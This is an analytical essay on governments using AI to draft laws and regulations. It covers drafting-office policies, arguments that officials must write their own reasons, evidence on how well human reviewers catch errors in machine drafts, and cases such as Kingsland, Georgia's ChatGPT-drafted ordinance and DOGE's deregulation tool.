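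Australia's national drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, is more cautious. In February 2025, its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) described the office as "only beginning to use AI". The 2026 version, reviewed in May, lists uses such as routine administration, internal communications and searching or summarising internal work, but not drafting legislation. The office says that AI does not replace professional expertise, and that it does not use AI in ways that significantly affect the public without human review.

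Practice differs between UK departments. Rigby (2026, *Treasury*) told Parliament in April 2026 that the Treasury does not use AI to draft legislation. A day earlier, Dearden (2026, *Department for Business and Trade*) had said that staff in that department use AI tools for initial drafts, summaries and research, under a policy that requires a person to review or approve the output. That requirement is weak if an official can approve a text without reading it closely. In May, the Cabinet Office said that a "lead human drafter" is responsible for each piece of legislation, which at least identifies who must be satisfied with the text.

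New Zealand's drafting office has come closer to Ascher's approach by starting with a small task. It built a prototype to test whether AI could draft plain-language summaries of new laws. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, the results depended on breaking the task into small parts and having the legislation in a structured, machine-readable form. A government copying the experiment would also need expert drafters to judge the output. The office published its code and left several questions for a formal evaluation, including how good the summaries should be and where the tool should fit in the drafting process.

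## The case that officials must write the reasons themselves

Ascher would let an agency use a model's draft of a preamble if its staff could check the draft properly. Bridget Dooling, the law professor who calls policy decisions "human terrain", would not, however thorough the check. Some officials have a duty to give reasons for their decisions, and Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, argues that writing the reasons down is part of working out whether they are any good. She therefore argues that officials who hand over the writing breach their duty, even if they read and approve the result.

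### Who owes the public reasons

Dooling compared legislators, judges and regulators and found that regulators have the strongest legal duty to put their reasons in writing. She had expected judges to have the strongest duty, but they often explain their rulings without being legally required to. For US agencies, the duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how they make regulations, and from court decisions that interpret it. Ascher and Lewis point out that the APA allows an agency to act only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", which includes the public's comments.

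People defend this duty on different grounds. Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving*, stresses the effects of giving reasons publicly, which lets the people affected assess a rule and can improve decisions, deter abuses of authority and keep officials closer to the law. Kochan (2026) finds a moral basis in the Declaration of Independence, whose signers treated stating their reasons as a matter of duty and respect, not only as a way to persuade. If only the effects count, a machine-written preamble that had the same effects would do just as well, but if officials owe the public respect, the preamble has to give the agency's real reasons. A trucking company that must replace its brakes wants to know why the department decided this, and it can't learn that from a plausible argument that nobody at the department ever considered.

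Few people would dispute the duty for federal regulations. It is much weaker for statutes and ordinances, so Dooling's argument applies mainly to agencies.

### Whether writing is part of thinking

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they reached a conclusion, sat down to justify it and found that the justification failed. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes judges and scholars who describe the experience, and Dooling thinks it is a regular feature of writing. Suppose an official has decided to exempt small pipeline operators from a rule. The official starts a paragraph on why their pipes are safer, looks for an accident rate to cite and finds that small operators have a higher rate than large ones. If a model had written the paragraph, the official might never have looked up the rate.

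Such stories show that writing can expose a bad decision, but not how often it does. Research on writing with AI gives some further support. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combined interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with AI suggestions. Reading and evaluating the suggestions replaced some of the writers' own thinking. Many were still forming their ideas when the suggestions appeared, and they developed the model's ideas instead. They did not notice this influence, and felt in full control because they could edit the text.

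Officials who edit an AI draft may change less than they expect to. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Edits were so rare and small that the researchers dropped their plan to measure their size and recorded only whether each person had changed anything. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model had received some input from each writer and many of its paragraphs may already have been close to what the person thought. Both studies also concern people expressing opinions, not writing rules. An experienced rule writer with accident reports to consult might resist a model's suggestions better, or might not have time to try.

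Officials can also find holes in an argument without writing it themselves. Some programmers look for errors by explaining their code, line by line, to a rubber duck. An official could similarly defend a machine's draft, paragraph by paragraph, to a sceptical colleague. Dooling says only, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." That is a good reason to make officials write, but it does not show that an official who skipped the writing also failed to think.

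### The objection to "a human in the loop"

Dooling argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that editing an AI draft does not satisfy this duty, because a busy official will find it too tempting to accept the draft's framing. An official given a preamble about the cost of a safety rule will correct the cost figures, but may not ask why it contains so little about injuries. On this view, the Transportation Department's promise that a qualified employee will review and validate final documents does not solve the problem, because the employee would still start from the AI's framing.

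This is why Dooling distrusts the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person takes part in an otherwise automated process, often by approving its output. The phrase doesn't specify how much the person does. DOGE used it to reassure people about a plan in which lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. Dooling also objects that it demotes people. Making a regulation involves a series of value judgements, such as how much cost is worth bearing to prevent one death, and she thinks that people should make these themselves. A person "in the loop" only supervises the process after the value judgements have been made. She would prefer to let algorithms "into our loop, not the other way around".

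This still leaves agencies many uses for AI. A model could look for regulations that cite repealed statutes, or for signs of fraud in a large dataset. Her argument about framing also seems to allow a model to criticise a preamble that an official has already written, but it rules out having the model write the first draft for the official to improve.

Dooling asks for more than other critics say the law requires. Ascher and Lewis object to rubber-stamping, but they leave open what the law requires when staff do substantial work on an AI draft.

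Dooling's argument has a gap, because people can adopt reasons they did not write. A judge who reads a lawyer's brief, tests it against the cases and finds it convincing has adopted its reasons, and nobody would call the ruling a sham. An official could do the same with a model's draft. To close the gap, Dooling has to show that officials who start from a model's draft will rarely test it that carefully. That depends on how people behave when they review machine drafts, which cannot be inferred from the duty to give reasons.

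### When text stops being a sign of thought

Tara Aida, a former editor of the Harvard Law Review, argues in *Ticking the Boxes* that the APA's procedures use writing as a stand-in for intellectual effort. When Congress wrote the law, only people could answer public comments, so a long, detailed answer gave readers decent evidence that somebody had read the comment and thought about it.

Aida imagines that the Department of Housing and Urban Development uses DOGE's tool to revoke a housing regulation. The tool drafts the proposal, analyses the comments and drafts the final notice, including replies to the comments. A person reviews each document. To the public, the process might look better than usual, because the department could answer more comments individually. But perhaps no one there read even the best comment from start to finish, investigated it or discussed it with a colleague.

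One objection is that human officials ignore comments too. Some scholars think agencies become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it. Aida answers that the evidence on this is unclear and that AI could make the problem far worse. A person who has to write out a defence of a decision may start to doubt it. A manager can tell an employee to rebut a comment, but the employee may develop qualms while writing and raise them. If the manager instead tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", it will probably produce the rebuttals, and nobody will have had a chance to develop qualms.

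As evidence that agencies listen, Aida points to the legal test for when a changed rule needs a new round of comments. Courts would hardly need this test if agencies never changed their proposals. The point is fair, but it does not show that writing the replies changed officials' minds, since a meeting with an angry industry group could have changed them instead.

If AI can write an agency's reasons with little effort, how courts should respond depends on why they require those reasons. US courts call their close scrutiny of an agency's reasons "hard look" review, and *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) describes two theories of its purpose. The first is that having to write a detailed explanation forces the agency to deliberate. The second is that the effort of writing one shows that the agency values the policy highly. Under the second theory, a court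 could instead consider other evidence of commitment, such as how much political capital the agency has spent on the rule. That would show how much the agency valued the policy, but it would not make anyone deliberate.

The signal also weakens for agencies that write everything themselves. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that a text can lose value as evidence even when nobody used AI to write it, because somebody could have. A judge who cannot tell which preambles came from a model has less reason to be impressed by any of them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also warn that institutions that cannot tell whether anyone did the thinking may stop caring whether anyone did, as long as the text is good enough.

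Aida's remedy is milder than Dooling's. She would require agencies to disclose when they use AI in the comment process, and perhaps which models and prompts they used. She does not object to heavy experimentation, provided people do more than review the draft at the end. She thinks the procedures should change to suit models if they eventually become better than people at predicting, for example, which drugs are too dangerous to sell. Computer scientists might then review the code, and the agency might have to run benchmark tests.

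### Whether generated law has an author

If nobody wrote a rule, a court may also struggle to say what its author meant. Many legal philosophers hold that lawmakers create law intentionally, and that judges should look for their intentions when the words are unclear. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) separates three intentions that a lawmaker might have: to make a law, to give it this particular text, and to change how people behave.

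They apply this to the ordinance that ChatGPT wrote in Porto Alegre. The councillor, Ramiro Rosário, typed a 49-word prompt and within seconds got back a complete proposal with justifications. The 35-member council adopted it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário intended to make a law with certain effects, but on this account no one had an intention behind its particular words. A judge interpreting an ambiguous term would therefore have no drafter's intention to look for.

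Rabanos and Spaić conclude that this does not stop the text from being law. They draw partly on the legal theorist Francesca Poggi, who argues that even in an ordinary legislature, members share only the intention to approve a text under agreed procedures, not an intention about what it means. They also imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules in the forest and decides to live by it. The tribe later learns that a thousand cats produced the text by jumping on typewriters, while a person copied out whatever made sense. Although the book had no lawmaker, Rabanos and Spaić think the tribe's use of it to settle disputes and teach its children can be enough to make it law. They leave open whether anyone should make law this way.

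Their argument is persuasive for binding text, and it helps show why reasons are different. A fine is binding because a legislature or agency adopted it through the right procedure, whoever chose the words. A preamble is supposed to report why the agency acted, so it is false if nobody at the agency had those reasons. The tribe can adopt the cats' ban on fishing in spring, but if a child asks why the ban exists, there is no answer until somebody in the tribe thinks of one.

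### Officials already sign what others wrote

The most serious objection to Dooling is that officials have always put their names to other people's writing. If signing someone else's reasons breaches the duty, officials were breaching it long before ChatGPT. Agency heads sign regulations drafted by their staff, often with outside help. Dooling's own research with Rachel Augustine Potter, collected in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking*, documents this help. They surveyed agencies and interviewed 45 officials, contractors and other experts, and found that contractors help with nearly every task in rulemaking.

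Dooling accepts part of this. She says agencies should not outsource their reasons to anyone, "not stakeholders, not contractors, not machines". But she does not expect a Cabinet secretary to draft rules, because a rule is the product of the whole agency. When staff write a preamble, the agency is giving its own reasons, whereas contractors, lobbyists and AI systems are outsiders.

A dispute about presidential signatures suggests a better way to put this reply. In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, had a bill signed into law with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The White House relied on a 2005 Justice Department opinion that a president may delegate the physical act of signing but not the decision to sign. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the case to show how a machine can separate the act from the decision, which handwriting had kept together. Something similar applies to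 preambles. When a secretary leaves the writing to staff, somebody at the agency still decides which study to rely on and which objection to answer, and can go back to the secretary if the argument fails. If a model writes the preamble, there may be nobody who made those decisions.

This works well for staff but less well for contractors. Contractors can certainly think, and some who have spent years inside an agency doing the same work as its employees may know the files better than an employee who arrived last month. The usual worries about them are dependence and accountability. A review in Jotwell describes Dooling and Potter's fear of a "doom loop", in which contractors stop being a temporary measure, and their fear that the public can no longer see who is responsible for a rule. Those are good reasons to limit contractors, but they have little to do with whether writing is thinking.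 Dooling's position is consistent, since she would bar both contractors and machines from writing the reasons. But it implies that a good deal of ordinary rulemaking is improper, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far.

The reply also applies only to reasons. Dooling's claim covers preambles and their supporting analysis, and it does not extend easily to the binding text. If engineers have decided that operators must inspect a pipe every year and have written down why, a model can put the requirement into the format of the Code of Federal Regulations without changing their reasoning.

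Wording can contain policy. Unlike "every 12 months", "once each calendar year" allows an operator to inspect in January of one year and December of the next, almost two years apart. If a model uses the second phrase and nobody notices the subtle difference, the model's wording sets safety policy. In a preamble, however, a model may shorten an official's sentences without changing anything of substance. So a rule that people must write preambles and machines may write the rest would divide the work slightly wrongly. People need to make the policy choices wherever they occur in the document, and some of those choices become visible only to someone who is trying to write the sentence.

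### A constitutional amendment in California

Dooling's duty to give reasons is of little help in protecting human choices in the making of statutes. NPR reported on 7 December 2026 that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment that day to forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in the legislative process. The limit would be unusual, since according to McQue no regulation restricts the use of AI to write laws or requires a human drafter.

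Krell does not want to ban AI from drafting altogether, and legislators could still use it for research and to compile, compare and summarise laws. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. For the amendment to take effect, two-thirds of both the Assembly and the Senate must pass it, and then voters must approve it. Krell chose this route over an ordinary bill partly to put the question to the public.

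She argues on democratic grounds that "AI is not the 4th branch of government." People outside California share this feeling. In October, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a backlash after citing Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies should be allowed to attend Cabinet meetings. Coglianese summed up the public's reaction as "We elected a president, not an algorithm", and thinks Americans may feel the same way.

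Ryan Calo, the law professor who thought AI might do better than 20-year-old interns, objects that such a ban needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. It is unclear what Krell's amendment would forbid. If Porto Alegre's law had been passed in California under the amendment, a court would have had to decide whether AI replaced human decision-making when a councillor chose the subject, a model wrote every word and the council voted. If the vote counts as the human decision, the amendment would hardly ever apply, because legislators always vote. If the drafting counts, a law could be void because one member's office used a chatbot for the first version, even if committees then spent months amending it. Krell did not explain who would decide whether AI had replaced human judgement, or how they would find out.

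The penalty could also make AI drafting harder to discover. Some legislators now disclose it, including Clyde Vanel, a New York Assembly member, who said in 2023 that a model had helped to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Rosário kept quiet until the Porto Alegre ordinance had passed because he believed that the council would not have voted on it otherwise. If disclosure could void a law years later, more legislators would have reason to hide their use of AI. A requirement to disclose AI drafting before the vote, with a modest penalty for hiding it, would be easier to enforce, and members would at least know which bills to read with extra care.

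## Do human reviewers catch the errors in machine drafts?

Telling legislators that a model wrote a bill is useful only if they can then find what is wrong with it. Fast drafting and Ascher's more cautious approach both depend on the same skill. Yet nobody has measured well how many errors people catch in machine-drafted rules. The clearest account of this gap comes from the courts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI, which generally let lawyers use AI but expect them to review the text carefully before filing it. Williams works for one of those courts and for the University at Buffalo.

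### Three figures, one of them missing

Williams argues that before relying on a tool, people need to know how often it fails, how much harm its failures do, and how likely someone is to catch a failure in time. Engineers use the same three figures to analyse the risk of a faulty part. Legal researchers have begun to measure how often AI tools fail. One team found that general-purpose language models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and another found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33%. Those results are old by the standards of this field. Neither team graded how serious the errors were or measured how many a lawyer would have noticed, and Williams reports that the research generally has the same gap.

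Researchers have figures for how many errors drafts contain but not for the share that reviewers catch, which can matter as much. As the earlier comparison of human and machine drafts showed, a draft with fewer errors may be no safer for the public if reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

A reviewer who sends back every draft will catch every error, so Williams pairs the catch rate with the rate at which reviewers accept correct text. Researchers have measured both for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, and lawyers could borrow their methods.

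Courts and bar associations have mostly relied on procedure. Williams lists written policies, training, private trials of a tool and a duty to review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented content. The policy did not specify how much checking the tool needed for that task.

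The American Bar Association advises lawyers to consult people who understand a tool's capabilities and limits, but Williams points out that these experts have no settled body of evidence to rely on either. The association also accepts less checking where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, which is sensible if the new task resembles the old one. A lawyer who has used a model to summarise short documents may not realise that this is little evidence of how well it can argue from long ones or understand another state's law.

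### What a reader can find in a draft

A reviewer can find an error of commission, such as an invented citation, by looking up the case. Williams agrees with Ascher that finding an error of omission, such as a missing authority, requires redoing the model's work, and concludes that reading the output cannot satisfy a duty of review "even in principle". A New York judge has described a common example, AI-generated filings that ignore appellate decisions binding on the court. Every case cited in such a filing may be real and correctly quoted. Similarly, a regulation on kitchens in care homes might cite the right statute but overlook an existing regulation that sets different storage temperatures.

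Williams's claim is probably too strong for some omissions. Experienced reviewers have a good idea of what a draft should contain before they open it. A fire officer will notice at once that a nightclub ordinance has no section on exits, without having to draft their own. The claim holds best for gaps that few readers would expect, such as a missing amendment that passed last month. If so, catching omissions depends heavily on what reviewers already know, and a veteran might find more of them in an afternoon than a new employee would in a week.

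Errors of commission also differ in how easy they are to find. Williams describes a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who put deliberate citation errors into legal briefs and measured how well AI systems found them. The system that found the most caught 83%, but it also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. If the briefs contained 100 bad citations, a person would have to check at least 166 warnings to confirm 83 errors. The systems reliably spotted nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were unreliable at spotting wrong page references and real cases that the brief had misrepresented.

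These results are for software, and a lawyer who reads the cited case may be much better at noticing that a brief misrepresents it. But a lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will also miss the error. This matters more as models improve, because a model that looks up its sources will invent fewer of them, and a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones that a quick check misses.

Researchers could test human reviewers in a similar way by changing one figure and deleting one exception in a regulation that works, then counting how many agency lawyers notice each change. Williams warns that a result for one document does not apply to another, because each generated text is different. The test could not show that a particular draft was sound, but it could show whether reviewers usually or rarely notice a deleted exception.

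### Experiments and court records

Most of the experiments concern simpler work than reviewing draft laws. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites. Participants did an annotation task, in which people label or extract data, and an AI system suggested the answers. The researchers varied how good the first three suggestions were, whether accurate work earned extra money, and whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it.

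Requiring people to supply corrections made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation tended to rely on it too much.

An agency lawyer who finds a problem in a draft usually has to help fix it, perhaps within two days. If the result carries over to agencies, they might catch more errors by letting reviewers mark problems for someone else to fix. They should also be wary of choosing reviewers from the staff who are keenest on the tool. However, the participants were not lawyers checking a regulation, little depended on their answers, and each suggestion was small enough to check by itself. An expert whose name goes on the document might be more careful. On the other hand, the experiment tested people on errors they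 could see, which should be easier to catch.

People who sign court filings have more at stake, because courts can punish them for citing cases that do not exist. Even so, a public database that Williams cites lists more than 2,293 incidents involving AI hallucinations, meaning content that a model has made up. In many of them, someone signed a filing that cited a nonexistent case, which is one of the easiest errors to check. Professional duties and the threat of punishment do not guarantee that anyone checks.

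The database does not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers removed before filing. AI use in court is also common enough that 2,293 incidents could be a small share of the total. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the share with text that detection software attributed to AI rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Some of the filers had no lawyer, and some people who signed may not have tried to review the text at all, so their errors would not show that a reviewer looked and missed something.

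False citations are easier to catch in court filings than in rules, because the other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look up every citation and can tell the judge when one is false. A city ordinance may have no opponent to check it until someone wants to build something.

### An ordinance in Kingsland, Georgia

Lee Spell has been city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, since 2014. He gave the reporter Steven Hsieh an export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh's investigation for Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, is unusually good evidence because it shows both the requests made to ChatGPT and the finished rules.

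Spell used a free account, which limits the models available. Kingsland has a small staff, so he often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and get out to construction projects.

In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT data centre rules that DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, was considering, and told it to rewrite them as a new ordinance for Kingsland. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026. Before the vote, one council member admitted they didn't know who had put it together but called it "really good work".

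The ordinance described in News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) must have looked thorough. It set size categories, day and night noise limits, limits on testing generators, and a 500-foot distance from land zoned for homes. Developers had to submit plans for power, water and sewage, and use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. The ordinance confined large data centres to land zoned light or heavy industrial.

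Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's findings. The ordinance's reference to one probably came from DeKalb County, whose *Data Center Text Amendment* includes a district called Heavy Industrial and has the same 500-foot distance and special land use permits as Kingsland's version. Anyone could have found this error of commission by comparing the ordinance with the city's list of zoning districts, and software could make the same comparison. Neither Spell nor the three council members who voted for the ordinance corrected it.

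The larger problem was that the city held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Proofreading the text would not have revealed this. Spell learned of the problem in April at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary, but he apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight".

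Skipping the hearing also meant that fewer people read the draft. A resident or developer who knew the local zoning map might have asked where the heavy industrial land was.

Reviewers looking only for errors could have missed one provision of the ordinance, which let the city manager waive the closed-loop cooling requirement. It gave the official who had the text drafted the power to exempt a company from one of the ordinance's main environmental protections. The council enacted the provision, whoever introduced it. It contradicted no statute and misquoted no source, so checking it against them would have found nothing wrong. A council member would have had to ask whether one unelected official should have that power.

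Kingsland adopted another ordinance in much the same way, this one on backflow, in which dirty water flows back into the public supply. According to Raw Story, ChatGPT offered to expand a draft into a complete ordinance, write a resolution setting the fees and prepare a guide for staff, and Spell accepted every offer. Two weeks later, the city adopted the package almost unchanged. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that its $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees.

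Catching an error like the one in the fees depends heavily on who reads the draft. An annual $25 charge looks normal to a council member, and nothing in the ordinance would make a careful reader suspicious. The superintendent could tell it was wrong from knowing how the charge was supposed to work. Having the superintendent review the draft before the vote would probably have been more useful than having the whole council read it again.

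Eleven days after the council passed the data centre ordinance, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone land for a nearly 700-acre industrial park that could include data centres. He withdrew the request after the submarine base's commander urged the city to wait. When city staff reviewed the ordinance, they decided that it needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning regulations. They had reached this conclusion by early May, about two months after the ordinance passed. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Spell recommended a moratorium. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

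DeKalb's commission had discussed its rules since July 2025 and unanimously rejected them on 23 June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Kingsland could not have known that outcome when it enacted its own version, about three months after Spell's request, but DeKalb's commissioners had not yet accepted the original proposal. Their vote does not prove that the text was bad.

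It is debatable how much of this was ChatGPT's fault. Officials copied ordinances from other places long before chatbots, and a person adapting DeKalb's text by hand could also have left in the wrong district. Spell's instruction was short, and the city was responsible for the missing hearing whoever drafted the text. But ChatGPT produced an ordinance that looked finished and required very little thought from anyone at city hall. A person copying in a hurry might have left DeKalb's name in a paragraph, which would at least have warned the council to look more closely.

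One city also cannot show how often review fails. Reporters concentrate on the drafts that went wrong, but the logs also include ordinary requests, such as policies on pregnant workers and discrimination. Spell may have corrected many mistakes outside ChatGPT, where the logs would not record them. The case is better evidence of how errors get through, since each one passed for a different reason: nobody compared the text with the zoning code, nobody held the hearing, and the person who knew about water fees did not stop the mistaken fee before the vote.

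### Chatbot text in the public record

Even the most obvious sign of machine drafting sometimes gets through. In June 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House from Florida, submitted text written by Anthropic's Claude with the chatbot's label still in it. Raw Story's *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills* (2026) reports that the office had not edited a word. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, describes the leftover text as the chatbot's advice, accidentally pasted into the public record.

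The label appeared in a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, not in text that would bind anyone. Some critics missed this distinction. Griffing (2026), in *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI*, quotes a question to Luna about critics who accused her of using ChatGPT to write "legislative texts". Still, other members may rely on a summary when they decide how to vote, and anyone who read this one through before submitting it should have seen the label. The most likely explanation is that nobody read it through. If so, we learn little from the incident about whether people can catch errors in a machine draft, and more about whether they look.

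It is also impossible to tell how typical the incident is. It came to light because of the label, so a similar incident would have gone unnoticed at an office that deleted the label and read nothing else.

Similar caution applies to the ordinance that ChatGPT wrote for Porto Alegre, Brazil, which stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, report that Ramiro Rosário presented the draft to the council without changing it. Passing it unchanged doesn't show that review failed, because nobody has pointed to a serious error that the council missed, and the draft may have been decent.

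### How good the drafts are

The evidence on how many errors AI drafts leave for reviewers to catch comes mainly from related tasks, and most of it goes out of date quickly. Older results, such as the 58% to 82% error rate on case law, are poor guides to current models. But progress may not be steady on every kind of error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that hallucination rates did not fall consistently from one generation of models to the next.

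Some comparisons favour the models. In research that Williams discusses, Salinas and colleagues had law professors compare AI answers on contract law with answers written by other professors, and the professors generally preferred the AI's. However, they were choosing the answer that was better for students, and nobody scored the answers against a known standard. An answer can explain a doctrine clearly and still miss an exception. The result also suggests that experts do not find machine text obviously inferior, so a reviewer may have little reason to suspect it.

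LegalBench, a standard test built by lawyers and computer scientists, contains 162 tasks from 36 sources and measures skills such as spotting legal issues and interpreting statutes. These tasks can identify models that would be poor choices for drafting, but a model that passes them might still write an ordinance for a district that does not exist. Test questions usually include the facts needed to answer them, while an ordinance has to fit a particular city. Williams therefore wants researchers to measure failures in the documents that lawyers produce, under realistic conditions.

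Testers can count only the failures they can see in the output, so Williams concludes that such tests set a lower limit on the true failure rate. If testers found serious errors in eight of 100 machine-drafted ordinances, the real number could be higher, and omissions could make up much of the difference.

Williams warns that a high rate of drafts accepted unchanged may come from a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer, so the rate alone can't show how good the drafts are. The Italian Senate plans to use a similar measure, counting amendments that need little human intervention. Kingsland would have scored very well on such a measure, since the city approved its water ordinance almost as ChatGPT wrote it.

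Lawyers do have good figures for one kind of machine work, which is helping to find the relevant documents among those that the two sides in a large lawsuit must exchange. People can read a sample, decide which documents are relevant and calculate what share of them the software found. Courts have accepted the use of this software on that basis for more than a decade. The check works because the collection is fixed and a person can establish the right answer for each document at reasonable cost.

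Some drafting jobs can be tested the same way. If a legislature repeals a section of its code, staff can search a sample of the remaining code by hand for references to that section and see how many of them a model found. Sorting public comments also involves a fixed collection, though people may disagree about which comments are significant. Writing a new safety standard is much harder to test this way, because there is no complete list of the hazards and exceptions it should cover.

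## Can review keep up with the volume of drafts?

Reviewers need time to catch errors, and a language model can multiply the number of drafts without adding any reviewers. Suppose an office gets N drafts a month, a proper review takes h hours, and its reviewers have R hours a month between them. They can keep up only if

N × h ≤ R

The office has 600 hours a month, enough to review ten drafts at 60 hours each. If a model raises the number of drafts to 40, the office can keep spending 60 hours on each while the queue grows by 30 drafts a month, or it can cut each review to 15 hours. People notice a queue and complain about it, but a shorter review is much harder to notice because the signature at the end looks the same. A fixed deadline, such as the Transportation Department's 30-day target, favours the shorter review. Ascher's principle that oversight should limit the use of a model amounts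 to keeping N low enough for the inequality to hold.

Over a month's drafts, the earlier calculation of the errors that reach the public becomes

errors in force = N × e × m

Here e is the number of serious errors in each draft and m is the share that reviewers miss. If a 60-hour review misses four of the ten serious errors in each human draft, as in the earlier example, ten drafts a month put 40 errors into force. If machine drafts have only five errors each, 40 of them put 80 errors into force, even with the same quality of review. If cutting the review to 15 hours raises the share missed to 70%, the total is 140. (All these numbers are invented.)

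Machine-drafted rules in the last case average 3.5 errors each, slightly fewer than the four in a rule drafted by hand. Supporters of fast drafting could fairly say that quality had improved and that the public had gained 30 extra rules a month. Whether this is a good result depends on the value of the extra rules. To keep the total number of errors at 40, machine drafts would need about a seventh as many errors as human ones.

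A model also frees drafters to review. In an office that spends 70% of its time drafting and the rest reviewing, moving everyone to review would more than triple the review hours. That could cover two or three times as many drafts, if good drafters make good reviewers, but DOGE planned on a much larger increase.

### The DOGE deregulation tool

DOGE promised in its slides that its tool would increase agencies' output 15-fold. According to Silver's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, DOGE based that figure on the assumption that removing one section of a regulation, from the first research to the final rule, takes 36 staff hours without AI and 2.4 with the tool. Lawyers account for 30 of the 36 hours and policy analysts for six. With the tool, the lawyers' share falls to 1.2 hours, according to the slides in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of papers that the advocacy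 group Democracy Forward obtained from the housing department.

DOGE also claimed that the department, HUD, had used the tool to complete decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. It is unclear how many people reviewed them. Assuming ten lawyers with 60 working hours each, each section would have received about 33 minutes of lawyer time, or two hours and 46 minutes with 50 lawyers. These decisions were probably only the first stage, in which staff choose what to keep or delete, so the 33 minutes is not comparable to the full 36 hours. Half an hour is plenty for a section about an office that closed years ago, but very little for one that other rules depend on.

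Silver, who worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for more than 12 years, calls the 36-hour baseline "highly dubious". One section that the bureau is considering repealing forbids companies to tie a loan officer's pay to a loan's interest rate or other terms. Silver and six other lawyers and economists worked nearly full-time for over a year on the rule that contains it. A much smaller team could repeal the section, but it would have to deal with the underlying statute, which is far stricter than the regulation and would apply automatically once the regulation was gone. Repeal would therefore increase the burden on lenders, though someone who read only the section might expect the opposite.

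Seven people working for a year is roughly 12,600 hours. If the repeal took a tenth of that, it would take 1,260 hours, or 35 times DOGE's baseline of 36. The comparison is rough, because the team was writing a whole rule and many sections are simpler. But a low baseline makes the cut look safer than it is. A cut from 36 hours to 2.4 could mean that software had taken over the typing and searching, while a cut from 1,260 hours to 2.4 would mean that hardly anyone had consulted the economists, the other offices or the lenders.

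Another former official, from the Labor Department, told FedScoop in *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* that DOGE's assumptions about reviewing public comments were "wildly incorrect". That stage often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. The article also reports that the papers do not show whether HUD has written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. They are therefore evidence of DOGE's plans, not of how any resulting rules turned out.

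DOGE's plan to repeal half of all federal regulations depended on the time saving. *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, a TechSpot article that draws on Washington Post reporting, puts that half at about 100,000 regulations. If each regulation is one section, deleting them all in a year would take about 2,000 people at 36 hours per section, but only about 130 at 2.4 hours.

HUD's papers also include a guide for reviewers, which made deleting a section quicker than keeping it. The guide called deletion "the default case". A reviewer who agreed with deleting a section selected "AGREE" and was nearly finished with it. To keep the section, the reviewer had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, and then look for smaller parts of it to cut. Deleting a section that the tool had recommended keeping took about one sentence. The extra writing matters because reviewers had half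 an hour per section, and because people who had to supply corrections in the experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues accepted more wrong suggestions.

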